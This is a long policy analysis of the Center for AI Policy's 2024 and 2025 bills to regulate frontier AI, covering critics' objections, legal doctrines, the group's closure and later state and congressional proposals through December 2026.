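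The 60-day delay applies only to major rules, not to any new rule, as Mowshowitz thought. He also thought companies could challenge the Administrator's finding of a major security risk in court. That is doubtful, because section 805 bars courts from reviewing determinations made under the Congressional Review Act, though companies could still challenge the rule itself.

The next clause was worse. When Congress cancels a rule, the agency may not reissue it in "substantially the same" form unless a new law authorises it. Under CAIP's bill, a rule would count as different if it changed at least one material threshold or consequence by at least 20%. Suppose Congress cancelled a rule for models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The Administrator could lower the threshold to 8 × 10²⁵, a stricter limit, waive the delay and put the rule back into force. Congress would then have to pass another resolution,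 and would need two-thirds of both houses to override a presidential veto.

Mowshowitz said Chilson had "a strong point", called the clause "clearly shenanigans" and wanted it removed. He suggested that agencies should instead flag any rule that might resemble a rejected one, so that Congress could mark it as already rejected and send it back. But sending a rule back would also need the President's signature or enough votes to override a veto, because the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress can't overturn executive decisions without going through the full process for making a law.

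The drafters also cited the wrong provision, 5 U.S.C. 802(b)(2), which only defines a date used in Congress's procedures. The ban on reissuing rules is in 801(b)(2). Mowshowitz repeated the error when he proposed amending 802(b)(2). Another clause in the same passage preserved the emergency powers "granted by Section 11", but by Mowshowitz's numbering those powers are in Section 16 and Section 11 covers appeals. A court would probably work out what the drafters meant in both places.

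The clause on the major questions doctrine is easier to defend because it states Congress's intent clearly, as the doctrine requires. Under this doctrine, which the Supreme Court applied in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress before it decides matters of vast economic and political significance. The bill tried to supply that authorisation by stating that Congress meant to delegate broad power over AI risks and that courts should interpret the law broadly. Mowshowitz disliked the tone and said the language should rub people the wrong way. But he thought Congress would be too slow to make detailed decisions itself, and that anyone who believed otherwise had "not met Congress".

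Under the last clause, if the agency made a definition or scoring criterion stricter, a court could not weaken or set aside the rule without clear and convincing evidence that doing so would pose no major security risk or that the agency had exceeded its authority. Normally, a court can also strike down a rule because the agency ignored important evidence or gave no sensible reason for it. Under CAIP's clause, a company with that complaint would have to prove that relaxing the rule was safe, which is hard to do for risks nobody fully understands.

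Mowshowitz suspected that a judge would laugh at this clause, though Gemini thought courts would respect it. He found the two exceptions reasonable and assumed that courts would strike down a rule that went too far anyway. Gemini was probably closer, since Congress can set the standard by which courts review an agency's rules and judges generally apply it. Mowshowitz was therefore too confident that courts would stop an excessive rule.

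In June 2024, eleven weeks after CAIP released the bill, the Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* ended the rule that judges should defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, so they would have looked harder at whether the agency had exceeded its authority. But the Court also said that Congress may expressly give an agency discretion, which CAIP's major questions clause tried to do. The decision therefore made the clause more useful to the drafters, and did little to help a company that complained a rule was unwise.

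Mowshowitz assessed the clauses one at a time and found most of them tolerable, but they look worse together. The agency could tighten its rules quickly, would struggle to relax them later, could bring back rules that Congress had cancelled, and would face weaker court review whenever it tightened a standard. Chilson exaggerated when he said the drafters were trying to avoid *any* check, but he was right that the bill would weaken checks on the agency. Deleting the 20% clause would fix the worst of this, and applying the same standard of review to strict and lenient rules would fix much of the rest.

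### The severability clause

Matt Mittelsteadt, a technology policy researcher, summarised the severability clause as "AI is too scary to follow the constitution", and said it meant that courts could not strike the law down. Mowshowitz at first thought the clause looked bad, but on reflection decided it was "actually good law".

The clause directed courts that struck down one part of the law to keep the rest, unless doing so would be counterproductive to reducing major security risks. If striking a part would leave the law ineffective, courts were to amend that part instead, to reduce those risks as far as the Constitution allows.

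Mowshowitz correctly noted that the instruction about the rest of the law is weaker than a normal severability clause, because it allows a court to strike down more than the unconstitutional part. This answers much of Mittelsteadt's complaint. If a court rejected training permits, for instance, it could keep deployment permits, or strike them down too if they would do more harm than good on their own. That is an odd question for a judge, though courts already ask whether Congress would have wanted the remaining provisions by themselves.

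Mowshowitz's defence of the instruction that judges amend the law doesn't work under current law. He asked whether all laws should include one, and gave the example of the Affordable Care Act's requirement to buy health insurance, which the Supreme Court upheld in 2012 as a tax. If the Court had decided it wasn't a tax, he wrote, judges should have been able to turn it into one. But the Court could uphold the requirement because the existing wording allowed that reading. Writing a new tax is a job for Congress. In *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), the Court removed the words "or indecent" from one part of an internet law but refused to narrow the law further, because it won't rewrite a statute to make it constitutional. Judges would probably ignore CAIP's request that they rewrite its bill.

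Mowshowitz acknowledged that the American system doesn't allow this by default, and wondered if he was misunderstanding something. Mittelsteadt was wrong to suggest the drafters wanted to override the Constitution, since they told courts to stay within it. The likely result was a clause that had little legal effect and was easy for critics to attack.

### The charge of incompetence and the new agency

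Jeremiah Johnson, a political commentator, called the bill terrible and abjectly incompetent, and said it would only hurt the cause of regulation. Mowshowitz suspected that Johnson said this hoping people would believe it and make it true. To check, he asked an acquaintance who worked on political causes outside AI and had a record of quietly getting things done. The acquaintance thought the bill was very professionally drafted and called it "a very good v1".

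One anonymous reader whom Mowshowitz chose is limited evidence. The wrong citation and the lighter penalty for never applying are real drafting failures, but they are far from abject incompetence, and a committee's lawyers routinely fix such errors. Johnson's political prediction is a separate matter, because a well-drafted bill can still alienate the people it needs to persuade. Mowshowitz thought the chances of a framework like this had gone up.

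The political professional's biggest objection was to creating a new agency. They thought putting the work inside an existing one would make logistics, enforcement and the initial build-up much easier. Mowshowitz found this plausible but thought a new agency also had advantages, since it could develop its own culture, move fast and attract better staff. The bill would have let the agency hire more quickly than usual and pay 150% of base pay in many posts.

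The professional's view has some historical support. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, but the bureau took a year to open and the Senate did not confirm a director until 2013. CAIP expected dangerous systems within 3 to 10 years, so a similar delay would have been a serious problem. More recent drafters have preferred an existing body. In a June 2026 explainer on a House framework, the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan said that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, already part of the Commerce Department, would lead on AI safety with $100 million a year. The centre has tested models but has no experience of refusing permits or punishing companies, so a law as forceful as CAIP's would have required it to build that capacity almost from nothing.

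## What became of the proposal

The 2024 bill apparently never found a sponsor in Congress. It had none when CAIP published it, and Chilson noted in Reason that summer that it still had none. In a May 2025 appeal for donations, Green-Lowe addressed why CAIP had no powerful sponsor for its legislation, saying that Congress acts on its own slow and erratic schedule. Since he was trying to raise money, he had good reason to name a sponsor if there had been one.

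The bill's novelty may have put sponsors off. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *RTFB* estimated that it contained at least 50 measures with no precedent in federal legislation, and called it "highly unrealistic". The commenter compared CAIP to a novice baker who invents a whole recipe, gets a mess, and can't tell which ingredient ruined it. Another commenter, like CAIP, valued the bill because it would be ready in a crisis, but a sponsor would have to defend it before the crisis came.

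### Smaller requests

On 8 July 2024, Green-Lowe wrote that it was crucial for Congress to pass the bill swiftly. Sixteen days later, CAIP asked for much less. The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Proposes 2024 AI Action Plan* (2024) explained that the election had shortened the congressional calendar, and offered three short proposals meant to attract broad support:

- cybersecurity standards for the AI industry
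- emergency preparedness for current and future AI threats
- stronger whistleblower protections, possibly with payments for people who report risks

None of these involved permits or liability.

CAIP also endorsed about a dozen bills written by others. Green-Lowe said that three congressional offices accepted its edits, which included expanding the powers of a safety office. He wouldn't name the offices because that would breach Washington norms. None of the edited bills passed, which he blamed on an unusually unproductive Congress. A critic on an online forum replied that many bills did pass as parts of larger packages. This was a fair objection, since a slow Congress doesn't explain why these particular bills were left out.

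### The 2025 bill

CAIP published its revised bill, the Responsible AI Act of 2025, on 29 April 2025. Under the bill, a developer would have independent auditors certify that its safeguards against catastrophe were adequate. A small federal office would then check the audit and could demand more safeguards before issuing a deployment permit.

Green-Lowe argued that this would strengthen the auditors. Some developers already hired outside evaluators, but no law required them to, so they could give them only a rushed look at an unfinished model. Auditors could insist on proper access if a developer needed their approval and the government could reject a poor audit. This depends on the federal office being competent, because a developer that can choose its auditor has a reason to choose a lenient one.

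| | 2024 bill | 2025 bill | Earlier complaint it matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Registration from 10²⁴ FLOP, permits for high-concern systems | Exempts narrow AI and developers that spend less than $1 billion on training | Mowshowitz: threshold too low; Chilson: weather models covered |
| Review | Panels appointed by the agency | Private auditors, checked by a federal office | Chilson: too much agency power (in part) |
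| Permits | Hardware, training, weights and deployment | Deployment, after an audit | Mowshowitz: too many applications |
| Private lawsuits | Injured people could sue | Only groups with at least $1 billion in tangible damage | Mowshowitz: liability too high |
| Chip reports | A form for every covered chip that changes hands, by Chilson's account | Only from wholesalers that sell at least 100 specialised chips in a quarter | Chilson: a crime to give away one chip; Mowshowitz: covered hardware unclear |
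| Emergencies | Seizures, suspended permits, a moratorium | Government intervention, with compensation for innocent parties | Chilson: "dictatorial" powers (in part) |

The matches don't show that CAIP was responding to either critic. Green-Lowe said the changes were meant to make the scheme more Republican-friendly, with more private auditing and less bureaucracy. Republicans had won the White House and both houses of Congress since the first version, and a group trying to win them over would probably have made most of these changes anyway.

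CAIP also did not address some of Mowshowitz's concerns. Officials could still block a model if its audit did not satisfy them, so a developer they disliked was still at risk. The bill still created a new federal office, which was the main objection of the political professional Mowshowitz had consulted.

Both $1 billion limits have drawbacks. As training costs fall, a dangerous model could come in under the training limit and not be covered by the rules at all. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported spending under $6 million on the final training run of a model that competed with leading American ones. The limit on lawsuits would stop a group with $900 million in losses from suing under the statute. CAIP kept private suits only for disasters large enough to bankrupt many developers, and liability deters developers least in those cases.

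The forum critic also called the 2025 bill too prescriptive to last. The bill used 10²⁶ FLOP in parts of its definition of a frontier model, and the critic expected that threshold to cover too many models at first and perhaps none later, as algorithms improved. Green-Lowe replied that Section 6 let the Administrator update the technical thresholds, including to account for more efficient algorithms. The critic then said that the bill's methods of governance weren't future-proof either.

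Green-Lowe was right about the thresholds. The second complaint is fair but applies to most regulatory laws, and another commenter reasonably answered that Congress could pass a new law. CAIP couldn't have satisfied both this critic and Chilson, because the flexibility that addresses the complaint is much the same agency discretion that Chilson objected to.

### Why CAIP closed

CAIP ran out of money weeks after it released the 2025 bill. By May 2025 it had ten staff and had held 406 meetings with congressional offices in under two years. It needed about $133,000 a month and had about $150,000 in cash. In early June, the AI policy newsletter Transformer reported in *The moratorium fight continues* that CAIP had shut down for lack of funding.

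Green-Lowe mostly blamed the funders. In his seven-post series *An Activist View of AI Governance*, he argued that academic researchers dominated the staff of the main foundations concerned with AI risk, and that these foundations judged grants too informally. He estimated that the field had three governance researchers for every advocate, and thought the ratio should be reversed.

A former CAIP researcher gave a more mixed account in a post-mortem in late summer 2025. The researcher agreed that funders favoured research, and estimated that less than 3% of AI safety funding went to direct advocacy. Funders also set a high bar for advocacy because they feared that a clumsy group could make AI safety a partisan issue or use up policymakers' limited attention. But after talking to people who knew the funders, the researcher came to think that CAIP's own mistakes mattered more than they had first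 seemed. CAIP had hired too quickly, put people in unsuitable roles and lacked technical expertise. Staff disagreed about strategy, and two founding members left early.

A long-standing bias towards research can't fully explain why CAIP's funding fell by more than half in 2025, because CAIP had raised money easily in 2024. Green-Lowe recalled that several donors wrote six-figure cheques after a half-hour video call. The cause could have been a change in CAIP's reputation, in the political climate after the election, or both. Some funders told Green-Lowe that politics no longer looked like an effective route to AI safety, and others had heard from third parties that CAIP was a poor use of money. None gave him specific criticisms, so it isn't clear whether the hostile reaction to the 2024 bill played any part.

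### Disclosure in the states

The first major state laws on frontier AI safety did not require permits. California's governor vetoed an ambitious safety bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. On 29 September 2025, he signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks.

New York at first came closer to CAIP's approach. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). DLA Piper's *The RAISE Act* (2025) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December after the legislature agreed to amend it. The law firm Alston & Bird says the amended act closely resembles California's law.

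This was a retreat from the 2023 debate, when OpenAI openly advocated licensing powerful models, according to CSIS. Green-Lowe saw the same retreat in Washington, writing in May 2025 that Congress was barely willing to discuss legally binding requirements of any kind for American developers.

### Approval powers in Congress

Federal proposals for government approval returned that autumn. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act on the day California's governor signed the transparency law. Reason (2025) reported that the act would require developers of advanced AI to submit their models to the Energy Department for testing and approval. The senators probably didn't get the idea from CAIP, because their one-page framework of September 2023 had already called for a licensing regime.

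In June 2026 a bipartisan group in the House released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* explains that the draft relied on public disclosure instead of government approval before deployment. Licensed private auditors, called independent verification organisations, would check whether developers followed their own safety plans and whether those plans were adequate. The Cato Institute, where Duffield had denounced CAIP's bill two years earlier, contrasted the draft, which tried to create a more stable regime, with the government's ad hoc evaluation of models.

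Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, turned part of the draft into the FRONTIER Act. Obernolte introduced it on 23 July as H.R. 9925 with five cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Under the bill, an auditor who thought a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary, who could issue an emergency order.

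This combination of private auditors and a government backstop resembles CAIP's 2025 bill, but it could have come from elsewhere. A press release on Capitol Releases quotes the head of Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verifiers, praising the FRONTIER Act for using them. CAIP's influence would also be hard to trace, because in mid-2025 it told congressional offices that it was flexible about having its name attached to bills based on its work. No evidence so far shows whether the similarities are borrowed or coincidental.

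In mid-September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill.

By December the proposals had become much stronger. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that would each put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None of the three would override stronger state laws.

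| Proposal | Control over release | Who tests the models | Position on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised (Trahan) | Power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards | Independent verification organisations | No formal Republican support; Obernolte is not on the new version |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Approval required before release | Independent verification organisations | Introduced by a Democrat |
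| SAFE AI Act (Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Models must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block release | Government evaluators inside the companies | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |

The MONITOR Act is closest to CAIP's permits because developers would need approval to release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act has more in common with the rest of the 2024 bill. It would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against other people, and would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow or how much developers put into building a model. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start, a delay that Hashim and colleagues consider the draft's biggest problem.

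None of the three is law. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that hasn't passed by then will have to start again in the next one.

The White House has moved faster. Hashim and colleagues report that its "SI Force" has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, and they describe the MONITOR Act as effectively formalising the administration's current approach to releases. CAIP's 2025 bill centred on outside audits backed by a government power to block releases. But a later president could undo the White House's measures, which is why CAIP had concentrated on Congress.

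### Mowshowitz's forecast

Mowshowitz ended his review by saying the chances of "this type of framework happening very much went up". He gave no probability or date, although he had asked critics of such bills for that kind of precision. Nobody can score the forecast properly without them, but readers can still check whether events moved in the direction he expected.

For about two years, events mostly went against the forecast, and an observer in early 2026 could fairly have called it wrong. CAIP found no sponsor for its bill, President Trump revoked the federal reporting rule, the states settled on disclosure requirements, and CAIP closed. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill was the main exception.

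Mowshowitz's forecast looks much better as of December 2026. Members of Congress have written three serious proposals with blocking powers, including one for a full licensing system. Congress hasn't enacted a framework like the Center for AI Policy's, but if he meant that one would become more likely over the next few years, he looks right.

Mowshowitz seems to have made the stronger claim that publishing a serious bill had itself raised the chances. The timing counts against this. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, dates the shift in the policy debate to April 2026, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and the model's unprecedented ability to carry out cyberattacks. Before that, the White House had spent months dismissing national security concerns about AI and trying to override state safety laws. The alarming new capability explains this sudden change far better than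 a model bill from 2024 does.

CAIP's argument for having a plan and contacts ready before a shock holds up better than its hope of passing a bill quickly. The bill's text was still available when the shock came, but the people who knew the congressional staff had left almost a year earlier.
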